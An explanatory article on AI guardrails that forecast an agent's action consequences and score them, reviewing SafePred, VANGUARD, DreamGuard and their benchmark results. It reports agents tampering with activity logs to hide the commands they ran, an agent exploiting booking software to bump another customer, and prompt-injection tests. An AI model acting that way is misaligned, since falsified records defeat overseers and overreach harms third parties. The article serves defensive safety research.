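# Splitting AI evaluation into predicting consequences and scoring outcomes

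## What it means to split prediction from scoring

A factored evaluator judges the actions of an artificial intelligence (AI) system in two steps. A predictor forecasts the consequences of a possible action, and a separate judge, which may be a person or a model, scores each predicted outcome as good or bad. The system being evaluated is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for anything that chooses an action based on the situation. Many policies are now agents, which are language models that run commands, edit files and send messages to pursue a given goal.

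A direct evaluator scores an action in one step. An engineer who glances at a command and refuses to run it is a direct evaluator, and so is a neural network that reads two programs and outputs the probability that one will perform better. Both may consider the consequences, but they don't have to produce a forecast that others could inspect.

Much of the technical literature calls the predictor a "world model". In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of such models, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three functions. A policy maps information to actions, a world model maps the current state and an action to possible consequences, and a value function summarises the expected future return as a number or a distribution. One network may perform all three, but the survey separates them to help diagnose failures. An unsafe act can originate in the prediction, the objective or the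 planning, and treating the whole network as a policy obscures which one is at fault.

The split doesn't require a separate model for each job. In *How To Train Your World Model* (2026), one language model proposes actions and then, in a separate call, scores a world model's forecasts of what those actions would do. The forecasts also don't have to be readable. The robotics system in *EmbodiedSkills* (2026) has one function that forecasts the robot's future view as a list of numbers and another that turns the list into a score, without producing an image at any step. A human judge couldn't use such a forecast, which matters for some of the reasons people give for wanting the split.

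### The expected score

An action can turn out in several ways, so the evaluator takes an average in which likelier outcomes count for more:

score(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × V(o)

The predictor gives P(o | a), the probability of outcome o if the policy takes action a. The judge gives V(o), the value of outcome o. The evaluator multiplies the two for each outcome on the predictor's list, and Σₒ means that it adds up the products.

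Suppose somebody tells an agent to free disk space on a server. The agent could delete the audit logs, which inspectors use to see who did what on the machine, or compress them. The numbers below are invented.

| Action | Outcome | Probability | Value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the logs | Nobody needs them | 0.70 | +1 | +0.70 |
| Delete the logs | An audit needs them | 0.30 | −20 | −6.00 |
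| Compress the logs | Space freed, logs intact | 0.95 | +0.8 | +0.76 |
| Compress the logs | Some minor harm | 0.05 | −1 | −0.05 |

Deleting scores −5.3 and compressing scores 0.71, so the evaluator prefers compression, even though deletion is the better choice in the most likely case.

The arithmetic also shows how much each number affects the choice. If the predictor had put the chance of an audit at 1% instead of 30%, deletion would have scored 0.79 and won. Deletion wins whenever that chance is below about 1.4%. The choice is much less sensitive to the judge's score for a failed audit. With the chance of an audit at 30%, deletion beats compression only if the judge rates a failed audit at least slightly better than neutral. A reviewer who sees these figures knows to ask where the 30% came from. If a direct evaluator had returned only a score of 0.79 for deletion, the reviewer couldn't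 tell whether it had treated audits as rare or as unimportant.

### Savage's eggs and Hanson's markets

The formula is much older than AI agents. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage set out a theory of rational choice that strictly separates belief from taste. His standard example, in *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), is a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Savage defines an act as a list of consequences, one for each state of the world, and here the egg is either good or rotten. If it is rotten, breaking it into the bowl ruins the five good eggs and leaves no omelet, while breaking it into the saucer leaves a five-egg omelet and a saucer to wash.

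Two of Savage's postulates separate probability from utility. One holds that learning some fact about the world cannot reverse a person's preference between two consequences. The other holds that the prize doesn't affect which of two events a person would bet on, so someone who would bet on the brown egg being good to win a dollar would also bet on it to win a penny. Savage derived a numerical probability for events and a numerical utility for consequences from these and five other postulates. A person who obeys the postulates always prefers the act with the higher probability-weighted utility.

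Savage attached probabilities to states of the world, whereas a factored evaluator attaches them to outcomes given an action. P(o | a) is the sum of the probabilities of all the states in which action a leads to outcome o. When a person doesn't know what an act would do, Savage added states to cover the possibilities. For example, a cook unsure whether one bad egg spoils the omelet faces four possible states of the world instead of two.

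His theorem concerns preferences, though, and leaves open how anyone actually reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* record the objection that the derived probabilities and utilities need not match the agent's actual beliefs and desires. An agent that chooses consistently behaves as if it had a predictor and a judge, but a factored evaluator actually contains both parts, and its builder can get either one wrong.

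Savage's picnic example is useful to someone building a split evaluator because it shows what counts as a consequence. Someone who can afford only one purchase prefers a bathing suit to a tennis racket, then changes their mind on learning that the picnic will be nowhere near water. A fact seems to have reversed a taste. Savage replied that owning a bathing suit isn't a consequence. The consequences are things like "a refreshing swim with friends", and the person's preferences among those don't change. "Logs deleted, disk space free" has the same defect as the bathing suit, because its value depends on whether an audit comes. A judge who receives only that description has to guess about audits, which is the predictor's job.

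Savage doubted that anyone could describe consequences completely. A man choosing between a sedan and a convertible treats the car as a definite prize, but its worth to him depends on later events, such as whether he takes his long vacation in the sun or a family illness empties his bank account. Savage called a true consequence "an idealization that can perhaps never be well approximated". Every forecast stops at some point, so the judge scoring the outcome also has to predict what happens after that.

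The economist Robin Hanson proposed a similar division of labour for government. In *Futarchy*, he describes a scheme in which elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, something like gross domestic product with leisure, health and the environment added, and betting markets would estimate which proposed laws would raise it. For each proposal, the market produces two figures, expected welfare if the law passes and expected welfare if it doesn't, using bets that are called off if their condition isn't met. The law passes if the first figure is clearly higher. In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson described democracy as a system for aggregating values combined with a system for aggregating information, and said he would replace only the second.

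Nobody had tried futarchy in a government when Hanson wrote his manifesto, so the manifesto offers a design without a track record. Under futarchy, speculators who forecast badly lose money when an official measurement settles the bet. An AI evaluator often lacks this discipline, because when it blocks an agent's action, no one learns whether its forecast was right.

### Why anyone would want the split

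Hanson's argument relies on outcomes being easier to judge than to predict. He thinks it isn't very hard to tell rich, satisfied nations from poor, miserable ones after the fact, while it is evidently hard to tell beforehand which laws will produce them. People who want factored evaluators for AI rely on the same asymmetry. A policy more capable than its judge may propose a plan that the judge cannot follow, such as a long script or a change deep in an unfamiliar program, but the judge may still recognise a bad result when somebody describes it.

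Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, retell a case that ABC News reported from Australia. A man asked his AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking software didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, tested the weakness on the person at the front of the queue, and moved its user up to third. He immediately told it to undo the change, but it couldn't. Someone would have needed some knowledge of the software's interface to judge the agent's plan in advance, but not to judge the sentence "another customer loses her place."

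This is also why language models look like candidates for scoring outcomes. They learn from a great deal of human writing about things like broken promises, lost property and queue-jumping, so a model that could not check a difficult plan may still judge described outcomes much as an ordinary person would. This hypothesis concerns everyday norms and may not hold for outcomes that take specialist knowledge to appreciate, so a builder has to test it on the kinds of outcome at stake.

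A serious mathematical objection to this split is that a forecast computed from the same information a direct evaluator has adds nothing new. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for agents that write machine-learning programs and need to guess which will perform best, because running one can take hours. However long a predictor reasons, a selector that uses its forecasts cannot beat the best possible direct selector with the same inputs. The researchers then trained a direct evaluator called ForeCritic on 5,000 pairs of programs with known results. On 12,438 other pairs, it picked the better program 79.4% of the time, compared with 53–62% for general-purpose language models acting as judges. Its accuracy fell to 71.5% on pairs where it had seen neither program during training, which is still well ahead of the general-purpose models.

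This only partly weakens the case for splitting. The theorem compares the best possible rules, and Lee and colleagues say that it doesn't rank finite systems, for which reasoning through the consequences can help. It also assumes that the direct evaluator knows everything the predictor knows, whereas a strong predictor's forecast can give a weak judge knowledge it could not have worked out alone. ForeCritic also had thousands of examples with a known right answer, because every program that runs gets a test score, but nobody has thousands of labelled cases of agents destroying records that later turned out to matter. Lee and colleagues' argument is stronger where such labels are plentiful and the judge only has to predict a measurable score. Splitting can still help with rare harms and with plans that are too difficult for the judge to evaluate alone.

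### Choosing, blocking and training

People put factored evaluators to three uses, and these don't make the same demands.

One use of the split is choosing among plans. In *How To Train Your World Model*, the agent's language model lists its preferred actions in order, the world model forecasts what the agent would observe after each, and the language model scores the forecasts. The agent then takes the action with the highest score, or its own first choice if the world model produces no usable forecasts. The judge in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) gives every candidate a cost from 0 to 100 in a single response, and its prompt includes the warning that forecasts are "uncertain suggestions, not facts". Choosing requires only that the scores rank the plans correctly, but the more plans an agent compares, the more likely it is that the top plan won because of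 an evaluator error.

A predictive guardrail forecasts the consequences of one proposed action before it runs, and can stop the action or send it back. Lu and Bengio give the example of an agent that wants to install a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair the weakness, interrupt an essential service, or open a new hole. Explicit safety limits then determine whether the patch goes ahead, needs a human's approval, or is replaced with a safer alternative. Because a guardrail judges one action instead of choosing between plans, the size of the score matters as well as its rank. Adding 6 to both scores in the disk example would still leave compression ahead of deletion, but deletion would then score 0.7 and pass a guardrail that blocks anything below zero. The fallback that works well enough for choosing between plans would also be dangerous in a guardrail,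 because it lets an action run when no forecast exists.

The remaining use is training, where the evaluator's scores shape the policy itself. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) gives an example from a simulated laboratory in which the agent must make orange paint and then focus on it. The world model predicts that mixing the red and yellow paint produces orange. A critic, which is the judge here, scores that result higher than the result of focusing first, and the difference is used to train the policy to mix before focusing. Both sequences eventually succeed in the example, so checking only whether the agent finished the task would not have distinguished them.

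Errors are harder to trace when forecasts and scores are used for training. The training program keeps only the difference in value between each pair of actions, so if the policy learns something wrong, there is no record of whether the forecast or the score caused it. These errors can also persist after training. Wang and colleagues note that a policy trained on imagined results can retain the world model's biases even if it no longer uses the model once deployed.

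### A wrong forecast, a wrong score, and a true forecast that misleads

The predictor can be wrong about what will happen, and the judge can be wrong about how good it would be. Lee and colleagues put a ceiling on the combined damage for outcomes scored between 0 and 1. Let ε_sim be the largest gap between the predicted and the true probabilities at any one stage of a process, ε_eval the largest error the judge makes on any outcome, and H the number of stages. The evaluator's score then misses the true expected score by at most

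min(1, H × ε_sim) + ε_eval

With ten stages, a 2% forecasting error at each and a judge who is never off by more than 0.05, the total error can reach 0.25. The method is then certain to pick the better of two plans only if their true scores differ by more than twice that, or 0.5. This is a worst case, and typical errors will often be smaller. Still, the forecasting term grows with the length of the plan and the judging term doesn't. This is a drawback because the method is most appealing for long, complicated plans.

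Improving either prediction or scoring doesn't fix the other. Wang and colleagues observe that a well-calibrated predictor, one whose 30% forecasts come true about 30% of the time, doesn't correct a badly specified cost function. Omitting an outcome is worse than misjudging its odds, because an omitted outcome adds nothing to the expected cost, however terrible it would be. They imagine a robot whose internal picture of a room has lost an obstacle hidden from its camera. The robot forecasts a clear path and takes it, and a sensible judge would have approved the plan based on that forecast.

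A forecast can also be accurate about observations and still mislead about the facts behind them. Sensors, screens and logs supply observations. The facts that produce these observations, called the latent state, may not be visible in them. In sensor tampering, an agent changes what a record or camera shows without bringing about what the record or camera is supposed to show. The classic illustration is the SmartVault thought experiment, in which a camera keeps showing a diamond that a thief has taken. A real case occurred in 2026, when OpenAI's agents, during a cybersecurity test, developed methods for making an activity record show one computer command when they had run another. According to Lu and Bengio, about 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale.

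Suppose a predictor has to forecast that activity record. It forecasts the harmless command, and the harmless command appears. The judge approves, correctly, because nothing is wrong with the command as recorded. Both numbers in the formula are right for the outcome as described, but, as with Savage's bathing suit, the outcome's value depends on a fact the description leaves out, which here is the command the agent really ran. The predictor may well have that information, because the real command caused the false entry, and a predictor that gets the entry right may have to represent the real command somewhere in its computation. None of that information reaches the judge.

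## Building the predictor from a language model

Many recent designs for predicting the consequences of a computer-using agent's actions start from a language model, because its training already resembles that job. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. A log of an agent's work is also text, in which the agent's actions alternate with the computer's responses. Continuing the log after an action means predicting its consequence, while continuing it after a response means predicting the agent's next action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the same training method can therefore produce a world model or a policy, depending on how the builder orders the log. A predictor trained this way may also learn a policy's tendencies, which Scientist AI, a proposal for a predictor without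 goals, tries to avoid.

Ordinary training text teaches some of this indirectly, since people write a lot about what happened after they clicked or typed something. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) applied that knowledge to websites, where an agent often can't undo an action. Its system, WebDreamer, uses a language model to simulate the results of possible actions before the agent chooses one. WebDreamer did substantially better on three benchmarks than agents that only react to the current page, and it was four to five times more efficient than tree search, which explores by taking actions and backtracking. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Dreamer-7B, on 3.1 million synthetic examples of web interaction. It performed about as well as GPT-4o in the same role, and better than GPT-4o after further training on the specific sites involved.

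### Inputs, outputs and reach

A predictor needs at least the current observation and the proposed action. Most builders add the user's goal and some history, and the amount of history matters. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives its predictor only the seven most recent steps. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario that may need more. An agent sets up 3D lighting software that depends on one version of a graphics driver, and in a later task plans to install a newer driver to train a model. The update would break the lighting software, but a predictor can forecast this only if its input still includes the earlier setup.

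The predictor's output can be the whole next screen, a summary of what will change, a list of the safety rules the action would break, or a list of numbers that only another program can use. A full screen is easy to check against what later appears, but most of it is irrelevant to safety. A summary is easier to judge but can leave out the detail that matters, and a list of broken rules already includes a judgment of the action.

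The builder also chooses how far ahead the predictor looks. A one-step forecast covers the response to a single action. To look further, the builder can add that forecast to the log as though it had happened, choose the agent's next action, forecast the response to that, and repeat. Error already grows with the length of a plan, and having to guess the agent's later actions as well as the computer's responses adds to it. Alternatively, the predictor can describe the long-term effects without working through the steps in between.

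### When text forecasts are accurate

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested language models as predictors in five text environments. Given the real history of a run and the agent's next action, each model had to predict the environment's exact response and whether the agent had completed the task. Any difference in wording counted as an error, which is harsh in environments where several sentences can describe the same situation.

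The table compares the best of seven general-purpose models, each prompted with three examples, with a much smaller model that the researchers fine-tuned on recorded runs. The last column covers rolled-forward forecasts, in which an agent completed whole tasks inside the fine-tuned predictor and the researchers replayed its actions in the real environment. It gives the success rate of the replayed runs divided by the agent's ordinary success rate, so 1 means the replayed runs succeeded as often as the agent ordinarily does.

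| Environment | Best prompted model | Fine-tuned 7B model | Rollout consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 66.1% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0.0% | 48.9% | not tested |

Fine-tuning on real runs helped in every case, though the general models date from 2025 and newer ones may need it less. As the training data grew, accuracy levelled off at about 20,000 runs in the three rule-governed environments but was still rising at 160,000 on StableToolBench.

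The predictor's near-perfect scores in ALFWorld and SciWorld may be partly due to extra information. In those two environments, Li and colleagues gave it a full description of the starting state, which can include things the agent couldn't observe, such as the contents of a closed drawer. Nobody can supply a comparable description of a company's servers. The two environments are also simpler than a shopping site, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from the extra information.

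Small errors add up over the steps of a WebShop task. If errors were independent, a predictor that is right 79% of the time would get ten steps in a row right only about 9% of the time. The consistency of 0.67 is much better than that, presumably because many errors concern wording and don't affect the purchase. A guardrail can rely less on errors being harmless, since the one wrong detail may be which file the agent deletes. Li and colleagues partly solved the problem of accumulating errors by starting the simulation from real search results, which raised consistency for the GPT-4o agent from 0.56 to nearly 1. A builder can therefore improve forecasts by having the agent carry out harmless steps, such as searching, for real.

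Forecasts were also worse for agents that behaved unlike those in the training data. Li and colleagues trained their main predictors on runs by GPT-4o, and these predictors were less reliable for GPT-4o mini, a weaker agent that made more irrelevant moves. In SciWorld, replacing the GPT-4o runs with a mix from four agents raised GPT-4o mini's consistency from 0.49 to 0.81. A guardrail matters most when an agent does something unusual, and a predictor trained only on competent, well-behaved runs would be weakest in those cases.

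Li and colleagues also used the predictor as a simple guardrail. Because checking out in WebShop ends the task and can't be undone, the agent simulated the checkout first and went ahead only if the predictor forecast success. This helped all seven agents, but more checking wasn't always better. GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3% with up to two checks, but only to 25.6% with up to fifty. The researchers think repeated checks change the agent's context and push its behaviour away from what the predictor learned. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) likewise found that using forecasts more doesn't steadily improve safety.

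### How SafePred works

SafePred is a predictive guardrail for agents that operate a computer through its ordinary interface. Chen and colleagues contrast it with reactive guardrails, which assess only the current state and the proposed action. Reactive guardrails can therefore miss delayed harms, such as a failed audit after an agent deletes logs.

SafePred first uses a language model to turn safety documents into rules, extracting the constraints and prohibitions and merging any that overlap. Each rule gets an identifier, definitions, a scope, a description and a risk level. SafePred also adds a general rule that every action must serve the user's goal, to catch actions that look safe in isolation but lead away from the task.

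When the agent proposes an action, the predictor receives a text version of the screen, the action, the task, the rules, the recent steps and the agent's current plan. It then writes a short-term forecast of visible changes, such as a dialog opening or a file being saved, and a long-term forecast of whether the action will move the task forward, create obstacles, or do something irreversible.

Chen and colleagues motivate the second forecast with an agent they observed setting up a Python project. The project's instructions didn't mention a virtual environment, which would have kept the project's version of Python separate from the rest of the machine. An agent with limited reasoning ability might change the system's own Python version to get the code running. In the short term this looks like a harmless upgrade, and a reactive guardrail would probably allow it. But package managers and important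 services depend on the system's version, so the change breaks them, and recovery may require reinstalling the system. A useful long-term forecast has to mention those services even though nothing on the screen refers to them.

SafePred makes this long-term forecast in one go. Chen and colleagues argue that forecasting step by step is unreliable, because interfaces change and an attacker can intervene at any point. The WebShop results give this some support, but the SafePred experiments don't compare the two methods. However, a single forecast leaves out the intermediate steps, so a reviewer can't find the one that went wrong.

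The model next lists the rules that the action would violate and explains why. The system converts the violations into a risk score and compares it with a threshold (0.7 in the published cases). The agent can choose any proposed action that scores at or below the threshold. If there is none, the model writes an explanation and suggests an alternative, and the agent revises its plan and proposes something else. The published algorithm repeats this up to a fixed number of times and doesn't specify what happens when the attempts run out.

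In one published case, an agent had to write and test a script that made a folder read-only. The script needed an administrator password to run. The predictor forecast that the agent would type the literal word "password" at the prompt, which broke a rule against arbitrary decisions and scored 0.8. SafePred blocked the action and told the agent to leave the password to the user. The agent then proposed to wait, which scored 0.0.

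### What the SafePred results support

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks involving malicious instructions or an agent's own misbehaviour, and on WASP, which plants malicious instructions on GitHub and Reddit pages. GPT-4o acted as the agent, and the guardrail used Qwen3-Max, a large language model from Alibaba. They compared SafePred with a general safety prompt, a prompt containing the structured rules, and HarmonyGuard, a reactive guardrail that also gives the agent feedback. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the safety rules.

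| Guardrail | OS-Harm compliance | OS-Harm tasks completed | WASP compliance | WASP tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| Safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Rules in the prompt | 92.0% | 17.0% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The paper's headline claims of over 97.6% safety and up to 21.4% better task performance than reactive baselines come from these figures. The 21.4 is the percentage-point gap between SafePred and HarmonyGuard in WASP tasks completed. SafePred came first on all four measures, but the researchers had drawn its rules from the papers that introduced the benchmarks. A company's own rules are unlikely to match the dangers its agents face as closely as SafePred's rules matched the benchmarks.

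The evidence that SafePred prevents delayed harm, its main purpose, is thin. Chen and colleagues identified 44 long-term risk tasks in OS-Harm. The unguarded agent complied on 41 of them (93.2%), and SafePred raised this to all 44. The plain safety prompt also reached 100%, but the agent then completed hardly any of the tasks. SafePred's reported completion rate for these tasks is 35%, the same as its rate on the whole benchmark. This may be a copying error, since no whole number out of 44 gives 35%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks contain few delayed or cumulative harms.

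It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from better forecasts. When guardrails labeled individual recorded steps from WASP as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time, HarmonyGuard 89.5%, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a separate safety model, 89.4% with fewer false alarms. The gap is much larger when the guardrail can also guide the agent. This suggests much of SafePred's advantage comes from explaining the problem and revising the plan, which a reactive guardrail could also do.

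On average, the guardrail raised token use from about 133,000 to 248,000 and roughly tripled latency. To reduce the size of the model required, Chen and colleagues trained SafePred-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on about 1,500 responses from larger models. With SafePred-8B, the agent reached 94% compliance on OS-Harm and completed 23% of tasks, compared with 99% and 35% for the version that uses Qwen3-Max. The training responses also came from OS-Harm, so these results are little evidence of how the small model would do elsewhere.

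### One model for both jobs

SafePred only partly separates prediction from scoring. It uses a single prompt to have one language model forecast the outcome, identify broken rules and write guidance. The model gives its forecast before its verdict, but both are in the same response.

This makes shared blind spots more likely. Wang and colleagues warn that combining a forecast and a score in one system can create common-mode failure, in which a single fault causes both parts to fail. A model that doesn't treat a visible password as important may leave it out of the forecast and also fail to flag it when scoring. A second model with different training might flag it, but only if the forecast mentions it.

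The judging stage also receives the agent's reasoning and recent actions along with the forecast, and its instructions tell it to consider them, so an argument that misled the agent can reach the judge too. Chen and colleagues report that SafePred fails mainly when it treats malicious text on the screen as a generic warning and doesn't distinguish it from harmless content. A judge that received only the sentence "the agent emails the user's login details to a stranger" would have an easier question.

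Finally, the results make it hard to tell which part failed. The researchers measured compliance, task completion and the accuracy of safety labels, but didn't check how often the forecasts came true. The scores don't help much either, because in the four published cases SafePred gave the same score, 0.8, to an attempt to send task instructions to a stranger, a guessed password, a code edit that would have broken a program, and a pointless repeated click. A separate judge with a proper scale of values would presumably give them different scores.

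A builder could fix much of this by forecasting in one call and judging in another, with no rules or agent reasoning in the first. But a predictor without the rules may not know which details to mention. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to separate designs in general, arguing that a predictor may omit evidence the judge needs if it doesn't learn to distinguish risky outcomes from safe ones.

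### Training the forecast and the verdict together

Xiong and colleagues' guardrail, VANGUARD, is also a single model, but it works in two passes. It first writes a summary of how the agent's run is likely to continue, then reads the run so far together with that summary and gives a verdict. They trained it on 75,180 examples from simulated runs, with safety labels and summaries of the actual continuation written by GPT-5.5.

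During training, the model writes several forecasts for the same unfinished run and several verdicts for each forecast. A verdict earns a reward mainly for matching the correct label. A forecast earns

reward = (1 − λ) × similarity + λ × usefulness

Similarity measures how closely the forecast matches the actual continuation, and usefulness is the average reward of the verdicts based on the forecast. The researchers set λ to 0.5, so a forecast with a similarity of 0.8 and a usefulness of 0.6 earns 0.7. The model therefore learns to write forecasts that are accurate and help the judge reach the right answer.

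The next table shows the results of changing the design. Attack success is the rate at which the agent did something harmful, averaged over three benchmarks. The last column is the share of harmless tasks the agent completed on AgentDojo, one of those benchmarks.

| Version | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 7.2% | 68.0% |
| Forecast and verdict trained separately | 25.4% | 63.9% |
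| Forecast rewarded only for similarity | 14.5% | 35.1% |
| Forecast rewarded only for usefulness | 12.9% | 39.2% |
| No forecast when judging | 12.3% | 55.7% |
| True continuation in place of the forecast | 5.2% | 68.0% |

Training the two parts separately was the worst option for safety, mostly because of its results on LPS-Bench, a benchmark of long computer tasks. This supports Lin and colleagues' objection, at least for one model trained on simulated runs, though a separate judge much stronger than the predictor might still work. As the last row of the table shows, the agent did something harmful 5.2% of the time even with the true continuation, so on these tests better forecasts could remove only about two of the remaining seven percentage points.

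A forecast rewarded only for producing correct verdicts doesn't have to be true, and could become a hint to the judge written as a prediction. The similarity term limits this risk, but half the reward still depends on the verdict. Raising λ to 0.75 cut attack success further, to 3.4%, although the agent then completed only 46.4% of harmless tasks. Anyone who wants people to rely on the forecasts would have to check their accuracy separately.

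The experiments also show that VANGUARD's foresight depends on how much of a run it can observe. Attack success was 28% when it observed only the first quarter, 17.5% when it observed the first half, and 7.2% when it observed the full run.

### Forecasts as numbers

DreamGuard, which Lin and colleagues designed to be fast enough to run before every action, predicts an action's effects numerically instead of writing a forecast. A small language model first converts the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A recurrent network, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the run so far, then calculates what that summary would become after the action. Two other components use the predicted summary to estimate the risk that the action is itself hazardous and the risk that the run is heading towards a hazard. The system combines these estimates with those from recent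 steps, then passes, holds or blocks the action. Because the summary never grows, each step takes no more computation in a long run than in a short one.

The network is trained in two stages. It first learns to predict a numerical representation of the next observation, then learns from runs in which the first hazardous step is labeled. The target for the second risk estimate is 1 at the hazardous step and the step before it, about 0.51 two steps before, and about 0.26 three steps before. This teaches the network to retain weak early signs of danger. Without the second stage, DreamGuard intervened before the hazard in 9.8% of unsafe runs on a security benchmark called ASSE-Security, down from 34.8%. Forecasting also reduced false alarms on this benchmark, which rose from 9.8% to 25.4% when DreamGuard scored the current state instead of the predicted one.

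DreamGuard took an average of 25 milliseconds per call, while SafePred took between 7 and 19 seconds in Lin and colleagues' tests. On four benchmarks, DreamGuard flagged between 74% and 96% of unsafe runs, and SafePred flagged between 15% and 38%. SafePred's 97.6% compliance is a different measure, because it includes all the tasks on which the agent would have behaved well anyway. The developers of a rival system ran this comparison, on benchmarks that SafePred's developers hadn't used.

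Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard and set its thresholds on a single benchmark, SafetyDrift, where it raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe runs. With the same thresholds, the rate on AgentDojo was 29.4%. In a live test of 100 cases with a GPT-5.1 agent, the safety rate on the 48 unsafe cases was 72.9% with DreamGuard, 41.7% with SafePred and 18.8% with no guardrail. The agent completed 90.4% of the harmless cases with DreamGuard and 94.2% with no guardrail.

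DreamGuard gives up most of the benefits of the split to gain speed. A person can't read its forecasts, and a different judge couldn't score them without new training. DreamGuard also needs labelled hazards to learn from, as a direct evaluator does. An organisation that changes its policy on passwords can edit a document if it uses SafePred, but with DreamGuard it would probably have to label new runs and train the model again.

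## Scoring the predicted outcomes

A person or any capable language model can score a forecast written in plain language, but the builder still has to decide what the scorer reads besides the forecast.

### What the judge reads

The judge could read only the forecast, or it could also read the proposed action and the policy's reasons for choosing it. Knowing the action might help the judge notice something the forecast leaves out, but the extra material could also lead it to score things other than the outcome.

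Language models often react to how dangerous something sounds rather than how dangerous it is. Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, wrote 600 requests in which alarming wording and real potential for harm varied separately. A question about how to kill a Python process, for example, sounds violent but only concerns stopping a program. All 12 models they tested made mistakes in both directions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 65% of harmless requests that sounded alarming and answered 18% of harmful ones that sounded innocent, while Gemma-3-12B-IT refused 18% and answered 69%. Newer models may do better, and scoring forecasts is a different task from answering requests, but the judge would be the same kind of model. A predicted outcome such as "The agent stops the frozen program" leaves less room for this mistake than the raw command does.

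The policy's reasons can also sway a judge. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to score answers, and it gave the same answer a worse score when they removed the reasoning before it. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had language models act as jurors, with and without a statement from the defendant. About 70–80% of the verdicts were equally severe either way. That is fairly stable for a jury, but a guardrail that changed a fifth of its verdicts after reading the agent's own account would reward agents for writing persuasive accounts.

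A judge that reads the action may also ignore the forecast. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) gave models the same moral dilemmas with and without a written account of the consequences, and each model reached the same verdict 73–97% of the time. The models may have inferred the consequences themselves, or they may have judged only the action. A builder can test whether a judge uses the forecast by pairing one action with two opposite forecasts. If the scores barely differ, the judge is a direct evaluator, and the simplest fix is to show it only the forecast.

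### What the judge returns

A judge that only ranks outcomes from best to worst doesn't give enough information to calculate an expected score. In the disk example, suppose the chance of an audit is 5%. If a failed audit scores −20, deleting the logs has an expected score of −0.05, and compressing them is better at 0.71. If a failed audit scores −2, deletion is better at 0.85, even though the outcomes rank in the same order.

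One way to measure how much better or worse one outcome is than another is to ask a judge about gambles, a method *Utility Engineering* (2025) includes in its framework for measuring language models' preferences. An evaluator can set the value of a harmless deletion at +1 and a successful compression at +0.8, then ask the judge to choose between a certain successful compression and a deletion that might lead to a failed audit. If the judge has no preference when the chance of a failed audit is 1%, then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × V = 0.8, so V, the value of the failed audit, is −19.

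Such answers can depend on how the question is worded, and *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) warns that a model's forced choices can differ substantially from what it writes when it answers freely. To reduce the effect of wording, the researchers averaged over several question templates and both orders of the options, and someone building a judge could do the same.

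The judge can also return more than one score. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026), a test for models that handle images as well as text, separately scores risk recognition, the safety of the consequences and effectiveness. Scoring harm separately from usefulness lets the builder apply a rule to harm alone. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), the judge compares the predicted consequences of each action with a written moral precept, then gives a verdict, such as "contradicted", and its reasons.

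### An average or a limit

An expected score lets a large enough benefit make up for any harm. The builder can instead set a limit on the probability of harm and reject any action that exceeds it. Each rule can accept an action that the other rejects. In this invented case, an agent has to move customer records to a new server, and the limit is 1%.

| Action | If it goes well | If it goes badly | Average | Chance of harm |
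|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the records now | 97%, +10 | 3%, −50 (an outage) | 8.2 | 3% |
| Move them overnight | 99.5%, +6 | 0.5%, −50 (an outage) | 5.72 | 0.5% |
| Move them now and wipe the old copy | 99.5%, +12 | 0.5%, −5,000 (records lost) | −13.06 | 0.5% |

Moving the records now has the best average, but the limit rules it out and allows the other two actions. If the agent then takes whichever permitted action is best when all goes well, it wipes the old copy, which has by far the worst average. If it instead takes the permitted action with the best average, it moves the records overnight. A builder could also set stricter limits for worse harms, for example by requiring the chance of permanent data loss to be below one in a million.

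The average depends heavily on how the judge scores extreme harm. If the judge had scored the loss of the records at −500, wiping the old copy would average 9.44 and rank first. A tenfold error is easy to make for an outcome that few people have experienced. With a limit on the chance of harm, the judge only has to recognise lost records as harm, but the predictor has to be more accurate, because it must distinguish a 0.5% chance from a 3% chance.

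Risks also add up over a run. An agent that takes 100 actions, each with an independent 0.5% chance of harm, has a 39% chance of causing harm at least once, so the risk limit for each action has to fall as runs get longer. Scientist AI uses a similar kind of threshold, on a log-odds scale.

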